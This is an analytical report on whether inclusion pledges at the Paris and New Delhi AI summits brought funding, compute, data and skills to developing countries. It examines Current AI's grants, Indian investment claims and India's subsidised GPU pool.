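# Do AI summit pledges on inclusion bring real resources to developing countries?

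## What the Paris and New Delhi summits promised

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027. In Paris and New Delhi, governments discussed how the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, known together as the Global South, could get a share of the technology. They had largely left this subject alone at the earlier summits.

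A country that wants to build or adapt AI models needs the computing power to train and run them (compute), data in its own languages, people with the right skills, and money. Governments at both summits endorsed texts about sharing these resources. The wording of those texts shows whether they oblige anyone to supply them.

### From safety to development

At the Bletchley Park summit, which focused on the dangers of AI, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. Several governments then set up state institutes to test such models. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made voluntary safety promises. Large developing countries had little part in that summit, and India, China, Brazil and South Africa did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

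France broadened the programme. A paper from the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, lists five topics for Paris: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India went further in the same direction. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found fifteen references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The drop matches what the hosts said they were doing, although word counts are a crude measure and the New Delhi text does have a passage on "secure and trusted" AI.

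### Four questions to ask of a promise

Four terms help to sort what governments and companies announced. A pledge is a public, non-binding statement of intent to give or do something. A commitment is money or capacity that a named funder has said it will provide, whether or not it has done so. A disbursement is money that has reached a recipient. Additionality is the part of a resource that would not have arrived without the summit.

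If a minister announces at a summit that her country will help African universities train AI models, she has made a pledge. If her ministry then sets aside €10 million for this, it has made a commitment, and once a university in Dakar receives €4 million of that money, €4 million has been disbursed. But if the ministry had already budgeted the same €10 million for the same universities a year earlier under another heading, the additionality is zero, however promptly the ministry pays.

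So there are four questions to ask: what has anyone undertaken to do, who will pay and how much, has the money arrived, and would it have come anyway? The last is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. The evidence is indirect, such as the date of a budget or an earlier announcement of the same project. The labels on summit documents don't settle what kind of promise they contain, since some New Delhi texts with "commitments" in their titles are pledges by these definitions.

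### The Paris Statement

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Seven of the countries are African (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa).

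The signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and of helping developing countries with "capacity-building" (training people and strengthening institutions). They put "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among six priorities. Neither passage specifies who must act, so a government could endorse both without changing its budget.

One more substantial clause in the Statement reports that founding members "have launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects in data, model development, audit, compute, talent and financing, among other fields. A footnote in the copy kept by Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the founding members as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India, so five of the nine are in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The initiative started work under the name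 Current AI. The Statement includes no budget for it and does not divide the cost among the founders.

A separate Paris charter on AI in the public interest did include a deadline, though only for deciding what to give. The countries behind it said they would identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives in selected areas by 30 June 2025.

Before the meeting, the European Commission told the Council of the EU that the summit statements would be non-binding. Signatories therefore cannot take one another to court or arbitration for failing to help.

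The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. According to Singh and colleagues, the United Kingdom said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. They trace the American position to the vice president's speech in Paris, in which he called for attention to AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation. Neither government's stated reasons concerned access for poorer countries. The absence still mattered for access because the United States is home to most of the companies that own the leading models and the largest stocks of compute.

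### How India presented its summit

India's government set out its design in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing it issued eight days before the opening. It billed the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South. Three "sutras", a Sanskrit word for threads or guiding maxims, gave the principles:

- People: AI that safeguards rights, widens access to services and spreads its benefits fairly.
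- Planet: energy-efficient systems and responsible use of resources.
- Progress: growth and development through innovation and capacity-building.

Seven working groups, called "chakras" or wheels, sat under these. They dealt with human capital, inclusion for social empowerment, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, democratising AI resources, and economic development and social good. The Bureau counted more than 100 participating countries. The group on democratising AI resources had the brief closest to sharing, "equitable access to foundational AI resources".

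The emphasis throughout was on deployment. According to Singh and colleagues, India wanted to shift the conversation from who builds the most capable language model to how existing capabilities could serve people whom earlier technology had not reached. The examples came from farming, health care, schools and public administration.

The resources a country needs depend on whether inclusion means deploying AI or owning it. An advice line for farmers can run on somebody else's model and servers, and needs little more locally than a connection and a subscription. A national language model needs a large stock of GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training. A foreign company selling access to its product can count as progress if inclusion is measured by deployment, but may count as dependence if it is measured by ownership.

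Indian officials claimed to speak for other developing countries as well as India. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, and a co-author argued that the summit had turned attention from concentrated resources to the "democratic diffusion" of AI capabilities, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run jointly, agreed in a May 2026 brief that the summit had shown how these countries' concerns could be central to the agenda.

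Under "democratising AI resources", the Press Information Bureau's briefing gives only domestic evidence, chiefly the subsidised public pool of GPUs for Indian users. That part of the briefing contains no offer to users in other developing countries.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. Most of the bargaining over the text had probably happened by then.

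Published counts of the endorsers differ because the list kept growing. It stood at 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026, by the count in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more countries then joined, Bangladesh among them, as Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reported. On the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) the list had 92 entries on 31 May 2026: ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. (The South Centre and one of the Carnegie essays both give 92 as the number of countries, which is two too many.)

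The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia are on this list. Twelve of the ninety countries are African, up from seven in Paris. But Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission, which all signed in Paris, are missing. The list includes no reasons for absences, and these three may be missing only because nobody sent a letter. Their absence still weakens the idea that the Declaration represents the developing world as a whole.

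The endorsers come closest to a promise on compute in the opening passage on AI resources, where they "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They then "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic usage, to take note of a document is to acknowledge that it exists, without implying approval or a commitment to carry it out.

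The passage on science is similar. The endorsers recognise that removing barriers to research infrastructure "can promote" the use of AI in science, and they take note of a voluntary network through which scientific institutions could pool their research capabilities. The passage does not commit anyone to removing barriers or contributing equipment.

The endorsers give the most detail on skills. They list training for public officials, AI literacy, workforce development and better vocational education as needs. They encourage international collaboration and take note of a workforce playbook and voluntary principles on reskilling. They don't specify how many people to train, who would train them or how much it would cost.

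There is no clause on data, and the word "data" does not appear. The closest substitute is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI systems secure. A second commons, the Global AI Impact Commons, is for examples of AI in use.

The Declaration also contains no financial commitment. It gives no sum, payer or date, and governments can meet the only duties in it by continuing to cooperate. "Take note" appears six times and "voluntary" ten times. In the last paragraph, the endorsers look forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions". The Declaration does not include the more than $200 billion in investments announced around the summit, mostly by companies.

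In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data capacity and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to the South Centre. The Declaration's endorsers did not adopt the proposal in the text or even take note of it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had proposed that India include in the text a commitment by the signatories to open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), culturally representative datasets and responsible licensing. The final text uses weaker wording, stating that open-source applications and other accessible approaches, "where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt.

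Governments write binding rules on digital matters when they want them. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) compare the Declaration with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, that require the parties to adjust their laws so that commercial digital services and data can flow freely. On their reading, those agreements contain no real commitment to transfer technology or capacity. The comparison is a little unfair, since trade deals take years to negotiate and summit declarations take weeks, but it refutes the excuse that AI is too new or too fast-moving for firm obligations.

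The New Delhi text probably won wide endorsement because it committed governments to little. The United States had refused to sign even a weak statement in Paris a year earlier. A text that ninety governments could accept, including the United States and Iran, was unlikely to require them to pay for anything.

### The Charter and the companies' commitments

The IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page has twelve documents from the summit. Besides the Declaration, two of them bear most directly on access.

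The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI came from the working group on AI resources, whose chair, the Indian official Saurabh Garg, discussed its work in the podcast episode *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026). More than thirty countries took part, and they consistently worried that a few places hold most of the compute, that good data is hard to get, and that local services depend on foreign platforms. The group also produced a plan for a platform called MAITRI, though Garg thought the real work was only beginning. MAITRI is meant to connect governments and researchers with the basic resources for AI so that each country doesn't have to start from nothing.

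India's IT ministry counted 22 countries and international institutions as supporters of the Charter in early March, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). Singh and colleagues reported 25 by the end of April. That is roughly a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration, and fewer than the number of countries in the working group, so several governments that helped to discuss the Charter had not endorsed it. The Declaration's endorsers only took note of the Charter, although the podcast notes describe it as "adopted in the summit's final declaration". None of these accounts mentions an amount of funding for the Charter or who would provide it.

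Companies made the other set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed them, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as Indian participants. The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

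Neither undertaking includes money for developing countries. Progress reports are to go through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which is itself voluntary, as the South Centre points out. The promise on usage data seems to add little for at least one signatory, because Anthropic had been publishing aggregated figures on the use of its models in its Economic Index since February 2025.

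The language promise is the more interesting of the two. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it non-binding but the first of its kind, and credit years of research and advocacy. A company that tests its model in Hausa or Nepali will learn how badly it performs in that language, and so will its customers if the company publishes the result. The company doesn't have to fix the problems it finds. Still, named firms promised to do something specific, and an outsider could check whether they had done it, which isn't true of most of what governments signed in either city.

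| Promise | Sum | Payer | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Statement: help developing countries build AI capacity | None | None | None | Non-binding |
| Paris Statement: Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | None in the text | Founding members, shares not stated | None | Non-binding |
| Paris public-interest charter: identify each country's contribution | None | None | 30 June 2025 | Political statement |
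| New Delhi Declaration: more affordable access to AI resources | None | None | None | Non-binding |
| New Delhi Declaration: skills and training | None | None | None | Non-binding |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | None reported | None reported | None reported | Voluntary, non-binding |
| Frontier AI Impact Commitments: usage findings and language tests | None reported | No outside funder reported | None reported | Voluntary |
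| Guterres's Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | None | None | Proposal only |

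## Where the money went

Governments wrote no budget into either summit's main text, so any money came through separate announcements. In Paris, the headline sum for public-interest AI was $400 million for Current AI, the non-profit that grew out of the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. In New Delhi, the headline sum was more than $200 billion of investment in India. Current AI gives grants, while most of the Indian total seems to be spending by companies on data centres that they will own.

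### Who pays into Current AI

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. The MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. France put in €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, according to *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (The Next Web, July 2026). The release doesn't break down the rest by funder.

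It is unclear how much of the $400 million Current AI actually holds. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) calls it an "initial endowment", which would normally mean money the foundation already holds. The Next Web calls it "commitments", some of which funders may not have paid yet.

Current AI also has a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its total was $400 million at the launch and just over that amount, by an unspecified margin, in July 2026, so on the published figures fundraising barely moved in the first seventeen months. That leaves about $2.1 billion to raise by early 2030.

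Four of the nine country partners in the launch release are developing countries: Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. (The footnote to the Paris Statement lists India instead of Switzerland.) The release gives no amount for any of them, so their support is a pledge rather than a commitment.

In July 2025, Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, signed a memorandum of understanding with Current AI, and the Moroccan government backed it with money, as Yabiladi's *Current AI and Morocco partner to promote public-interest AI in Africa* reported. The money is for pilot programmes in linguistic diversity, health care and accountability. MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Joins Global Ethical AI Initiative Through Partnership with Current AI* (2025) calls the funding "substantial", but neither outlet gives a figure. At least one developing country is therefore paying into Current AI, and a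 fair count of what Current AI transfers to developing countries would subtract their own contributions.

The founders didn't design Current AI as a development fund. Martin Tisné, one of them, told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China are more "in the same boat" than they think. President Macron said it would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". A French or Finnish project could qualify for the money as well as a Kenyan one, so developing countries were only going to get part of the $400 million.

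Tisné chairs the board, according to his biography at the Groupe d’études géopolitiques, a French research group. He also runs the AI Collaborative, one of the core funders, and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. The partners announced the money well before there was an organisation to spend it. Current AI (2025) introduced an interim committee in May and advertised for its first chief executive in July, the month of its first general assembly. It hired Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

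### The first $3.2 million

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web. The projects include datasets for more than fifty African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

A machine-written news article lists the recipients as Masakhane and the African Internet Rights Alliance in Kenya, the Institute for Worldmaking in Lebanon, and Portal sem Porteiras in Brazil. These names fit the countries that The Next Web lists, but the article is weak evidence by itself. If the article is right, Current AI takes an unusually broad view of what counts as an AI project. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)* describes the institute as a cultural research lab that tracks, among other things,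 how major institutions acquire and describe futurist work by Arab artists.

The $3.2 million in grants is 0.8% of the $400 million, and it came sixteen months after the launch. Had Current AI spread the $400 million evenly over five years, it would have spent about $107 million by then. That comparison is harsh, because a new foundation needs time to hire staff and choose projects, and Current AI also spends money on developing products. On the other hand, funders often pay grants in instalments, so the four groups may not have received the full sum yet. By early December 2026, there was no sign in the press of a second round.

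All of the $3.2 million went to groups in developing countries. Of the three recipient countries, only Kenya is a country partner of Current AI, so local groups seem able to benefit even if their government does not back it.

Two of the same donors, Ford and MacArthur, moved faster through Humanity AI, an American grant-making coalition. It announced more than $18 million in grants in May 2026 (Ford Foundation, 2026), a month before Current AI's first round and more than five times its size. In September, it offered another $10 million, open only to non-profits based in the United States (Humanity AI, 2026).

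Africa has no shortage of applicants either. Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* reports that one call for proposals drew more than 800 applications. The hub runs the LINGUA Africa grants with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. Current AI most likely started slowly because it had to set up its own organization first.

### Products, and the argument about scale

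Current AI has also made tools that people can use without a grant. At the New Delhi summit it presented Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device built with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit. The device runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* describes a live demonstration that ran offline. The design is open source, and Current AI's invitation to the event, *Making AI for everyone*, described the device as a platform on which communities could make their own tools.

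A farmer with no mobile signal could use such a device, which makes it one of the more practical results of either summit. Someone still has to pay to manufacture and distribute it. Current AI's other spending in this area was small, at about $83,000 in prizes for the Vyoma challenge.

In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as the model, the safety tools or the computing power. Current AI also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build shared open technology for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that the big models serve poorly.

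The same month, it published a catalogue of open-source AI. The first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in depth, and anyone may reuse the underlying data, according to *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026). The catalogue is free for developers in rich and developing countries alike, but it doesn't pay for anyone's servers.

Bdeir says "scale is not always the measure" of the grants and calls judging them by size "the Big Tech paradigm," The Next Web reports.

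Bdeir says that missionaries' Bible translations have become training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities agreed to anything. A group that wants to get consent first and keep the data local has to work slowly, and a small organisation may be unable to spend $10 million well. Bdeir admits that none of the four grantees has fully settled who owns the data, and she regards working on that question as part of the grants' purpose.

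This justifies keeping grants small, but it doesn't explain why there are so few. The four grants average $800,000, and the $400 million would pay for 500 of that size. Current AI could fund fifty groups at once and still let each community work at its own pace.

Her answer is also hard to reconcile with the organisation's own aims. Ayah Bdeir's *Biography* describes Current AI as "structured to prove that public interest AI can exist at scale". She told TechCrunch that she wanted a free public alternative open to anyone, like the World Wide Web. With that ambition and a $2.5 billion target, Current AI has made scale one of its own measures of success. A fairer answer is that it is too early to judge the projects after less than two years, but the rate of spending is already disappointing.

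### The $200 billion announced in New Delhi

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the larger figure when he said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and "deep tech" (technology based on new science or engineering) in India over the next two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported the figure alongside the main company announcements.

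Two Indian conglomerates pledged a total of $210 billion, which could account for all of the money. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres running on renewable power.

However, Vaishnaw's $200 billion figure covers two years, while Reliance's plan runs for seven and Adani's until 2035. If both companies spent at a steady rate, Reliance would spend about $31 billion in those two years and Adani about $20 billion, so other investors would have to supply roughly $150 billion. The other investments in Nolan's account of India are far smaller. Blackstone, an American investment firm, led a $600 million purchase of shares in the Indian cloud company Neysa, and Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. Vaishnaw's figure probably includes the full value of plans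 that will take much longer than two years.

Both companies have had time to build only part of what they pledged. At a steady rate, Reliance would have spent about $13 billion by the end of 2026. The actual figure will probably be lower, because large data centres usually start slowly, as the owner needs land and a power supply before buying chips. It will take several years to find out whether either conglomerate keeps its pledge.

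This kind of confusion is common in AI funding. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories*, a report on European spending, found that headline figures often mix political targets, private pledges and legally binding commitments.

If the companies do build everything, India, a developing country, would gain real resources in the form of jobs, tax revenue and a great deal of local compute. Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, called the cost of compute the main obstacle to wider use of AI, and more supply could lower that cost in India.

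Reliance and Adani are building data-centre capacity to sell, and they will want to sell it to whoever pays most. OpenAI is the first customer of the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, another big Indian company. This capacity would not be aid, which goes to those who could not otherwise pay, and it would do little for other developing countries. A university in Malawi could perhaps rent GPUs in Gujarat one day, but on the same terms as it can already rent them in Ireland or Virginia, so the new data centres wouldn't help if it can't afford the price.

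Summit pledges may also include money that would have been invested without a summit. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* asks of a pledge that private investors made in Paris, "Was the capital coming anyway?" It concludes that the pledge mattered less for bringing new capital than for letting the European Commission tell a story of partnership, and that the investors had made it conditional on simpler EU rules. India's case is similar in that companies were already investing heavily in data centres around the world before the summit, and a conglomerate with a plan ready had good reason to announce it while the international press was there. The summit may have brought some projects forward or made them larger, but it is unlikely to have caused $200 billion of investment.

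### Offers to countries beyond India

Microsoft made the largest offer that extended beyond India, saying it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. "On pace" implies that the spending had already begun, and Microsoft presented the sum as building on the $17.5 billion for India. If the $50 billion includes that earlier commitment, as seems likely, about a third of it had already been pledged, and $32.5 billion remains for all other countries and for India in later years. Like the Indian data centres, it is an investment on which a company expects a return. Some of it may well bring cloud services to places that lack them, which is more than most signatories of the Declaration offered.

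Google announced two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. These funds are closer to what the summit texts describe, because the recipients would not have to buy anything. How much of the money reaches developing countries depends on which recipients Google chooses. Even if all $60 million did, it would be 0.03% of the $200 billion headline figure.

The United States offered technology, and Nolan reports no sum attached to the offer. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, said that "America wants to help" other countries achieve what he called sovereign AI capability. He meant that they should build their own capabilities on top of American technology. A government that accepted the offer would probably get good systems quickly, but it would be buying them.

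### Money that came by other routes

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers around the world. *Gates Foundation allocates $1b for equitable AI* (Faizal, 2026) reports that 40% goes to health. That $400 million equals the total committed to Current AI at its launch.

The foundation announced the money in its Goalkeepers report, not at an AI summit. A few days later it brought together 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. According to Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026), the coalition hopes to reach more than three billion people in five years, mainly by coordinating existing efforts better. Without good language data, a model could interpret a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her waters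 have broken as saying that she has "thrown away water".

The foundation has committed the $1 billion but has yet to show how much has reached anyone. Some of it may not be new, since the foundation already funded health, schools and farming in poor countries and could have relabeled existing plans as AI work. Still, a big donor chose to spend heavily on AI for poor countries through its own planning, which suggests that the American foundations behind Current AI might have funded similar causes without a summit in Paris.

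France's €100 million is more likely to be additional, because the French government hosted the summit, its envoy founded the organisation, and it had an obvious reason to announce something there. But France might still have spent the money on public-interest AI under another name without the summit.

The summit could also have influenced the Gates coalition. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in New Delhi to test their models in more languages, and seven months later Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation joined the coalition. The dates fit either of two explanations: the summit helped lead to their joining, or both steps followed from the same growing interest in new users.

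The UN's attempt to raise public money started before either summit. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General to work out voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building in developing countries. By the New Delhi summit, Guterres had turned this into a proposal for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, but no contributors had been named. If a government now contributes, the summit can take some credit for publicizing the fund, though the idea came from the UN's earlier work.

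The UN fund's three billion dollars would be 1.5% of the investment that Vaishnaw announced in the same week. But the fund would be more useful to a poor country without data centres, because it would pay for things the country can't afford. Reliance and Adani can expect paying customers, while contributors to the fund would be giving their money away.

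## Access to computing power, and what African governments sought

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. Singh and colleagues put US spending on AI data centres at $400 billion for 2025. India produces nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only about 3% of global data-centre capacity. *AI for Sustainable Development* (Anthony, Adepoju and colleagues, 2025) puts Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2%. Africa's share of AI compute is probably smaller still, because a data centre that stores bank records, for example, may have no GPUs. Only 5% of African AI innovators have the compute they need.

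In New Delhi, the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year for training and research and has about 125,000, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. Her figure for what Africa has looks too low, because fourteen GPUs running day and night would provide about that many hours in a year. Gitau may have counted only the time that researchers and start-ups can get.

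The need she described is small by industry standards. About 285 GPUs running continuously would meet it, and India's public pool has many times that number.

### How India's pool works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, eleven months before the Paris summit, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). More than 40% of that is for compute subsidies, according to Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. The state pays for access to most of this compute without owning the chips:

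1. The government invites cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU.
2. The winning companies buy the GPUs, run them and connect them to a public portal.
3. Users apply through the portal with a description of their project, and officials decide who gets how many hours.
4. Work goes to the lowest bidder until that company has no capacity left, and then to the next lowest, as Communications Today explains.
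5. The state pays up to 40% of the bill, or all of it for start-ups building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt).

In return, the firms that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2–4%, according to Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*.

The full subsidy doesn't seem to be automatic. The website veda.ng relays press reports of a deal for the start-up Sarvam to use 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months, at a cost of about $26.5 million. The state's share was $10.6 million, or 40%, even though Sarvam was building a foundation model. Gitau's estimate is modest by comparison. Sarvam's allotment comes to about 18 million GPU hours, seven times what she said the whole of Africa needs in a year.

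Indian ministers usually advertise a price of 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) per GPU hour. On veda.ng's reading, this is the price of entry-level chips. It could also be the average price after subsidy, since the average winning bid was about 115 rupees and a 40% subsidy would reduce that to 69. An H100 costs more on either reading, at around 140 rupees before subsidy.

### From 18,000 GPUs to 38,000

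Published figures for the pool's size differ mainly because they come from different dates. The original target was 10,000 GPUs. In early 2025 the government announced more than 18,000 in a first round (18,693 exactly, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026)). Further rounds brought the total to 38,231 by March 2026, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported in *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

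These totals count GPUs that companies have "onboarded", not all of which are in use. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that by June 2025 the government had approved 34,333 GPUs, but companies had installed only about 17,300 of them.

India's GPU total has barely grown since the New Delhi summit. On 17 February 2026, during summit week, Vaishnaw said India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). India also set a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. In October, officials were working on a bidding round for another 10,000. In November, the government's page, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand". Even if all 10,000 arrived by New Year, the total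 would be less than half the target.

India is also struggling to use the GPUs it has. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. In February, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use. According to press reports of a government letter, which veda.ng repeats, end users were actually using 7,418 of 33,099 GPUs. The two counts disagree, but both put use below half.

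Takshashila suspects that bureaucracy is keeping users away. In *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) reports more specific complaints. One consultant told her that a seven-day cap on leases makes it risky to adapt a model, since the work may not finish in time. The head of a research organisation in Bengaluru said many of the GPUs are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, and that first-come-first-served allocation would favour institutions that already know how to write proposals.

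Funding has also been slow to arrive. By 9 February 2026, the agency running the mission had received about $43 million, or 3.9% of the five-year budget. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists about $143 million in compute subsidies, but that is the amount allocated to users rather than paid out.

### Who may apply

IndiaAI accepts applications from researchers, academic staff, students, IndiaAI fellows, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies. Start-ups need recognition from an Indian government department. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record. Applicants register through Indian digital identity systems, and no category covers foreign universities or ministries.

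Other developing countries therefore get none of the subsidised hours. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities and 46 to start-ups and small firms. By August the government had approved 237 projects and chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Other countries could benefit if the developers released those models for anyone to use, but the developers keep the intellectual property and can decide whether to release them.

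Officials told Business Standard that companies in the scheme would be able to sell GPU time to anyone in the world. Demand in India is weak, and the companies had asked for this so that they could stay profitable until it picks up. Foreign buyers will pay commercial rates, because the scheme's own prices depend on government support.

Sharing its GPUs would have cost India very little. At the average tender price, the 2.5 million GPU hours that Gitau asked for would cost about $3 million, roughly as much as Current AI's first round of grants. That is less than 1% of the hours 38,000 GPUs can provide in a year. India had idle chips, so scarcity does not easily explain why it lacked even a small quota for foreign researchers after a summit week spent discussing access for the Global South.

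### MAITRI and the report on sharing compute

India came closest to an offer with MAITRI, the platform that Saurabh Garg's working group had planned. The name means friendship in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg described it in New Delhi as a digital public good "to be developed". Countries could adopt it, adapt it to their needs and use it to share compute, data and models with researchers and innovators.

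Garg called the approach non-binding, voluntary and modular. He didn't name a budget, a host institution or a first user. A platform like this could help match idle GPUs with people who need them, which is the problem India now has. But it would only be useful once somebody contributed compute, and no country had promised to.

At the same session, the organisation Kalpa Impact released a working report on opening up computational resources. Sushant Kumar, who presented it, said the team had worked on it for several months alongside Garg's group and would collect comments over the next few months. The report is research and does not itself provide computing time.

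Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, said that sharing compute across borders is impractical because signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay can matter for a service that has to respond instantly, such as live voice translation, but it matters much less for training a model, where a researcher sends the data once and waits days for the result. Training was a large part of what Gitau wanted. Seow's stronger objection was that many countries require certain data to stay within their borders. A health ministry may therefore be unable to send patient records to a data centre in Mumbai, however cheap it is.

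### Why smaller countries can't easily copy India

Sharma and Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, see India's pool as a promising early model but doubt that many countries could repeat it. India has a large public budget, many engineers and enough buying power to bargain with chip suppliers. Smaller and poorer countries often have none of these. Sharma and Munga think these countries could copy India's division of labour, in which private firms own the machines while the state uses public money to decide who gets access and at what price. Several African countries could do this together through a regional fund.

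Experience since February makes India's model look harder to copy. Companies bought GPUs because they expected demand from a market of 1.4 billion people, but many chips still sat idle. In the latest round, the government has promised to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to users as they apply. A company considering the same investment in Malawi would surely want a similar guarantee, and Malawi's government would then be paying for idle chips.

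South Africa instead has a state-owned Centre for High Performance Computing, which the science ministry funds and which gives computing time to universities, researchers and public-interest projects. The centre also serves institutions in the rest of the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of sixteen countries, so a researcher in Lesotho can use a supercomputer that Lesotho could not justify buying. Sharma and Munga don't say how much time the other countries receive, so the extent of the sharing is hard to judge. Neither summit produced this arrangement, since the centre opened in 2007.

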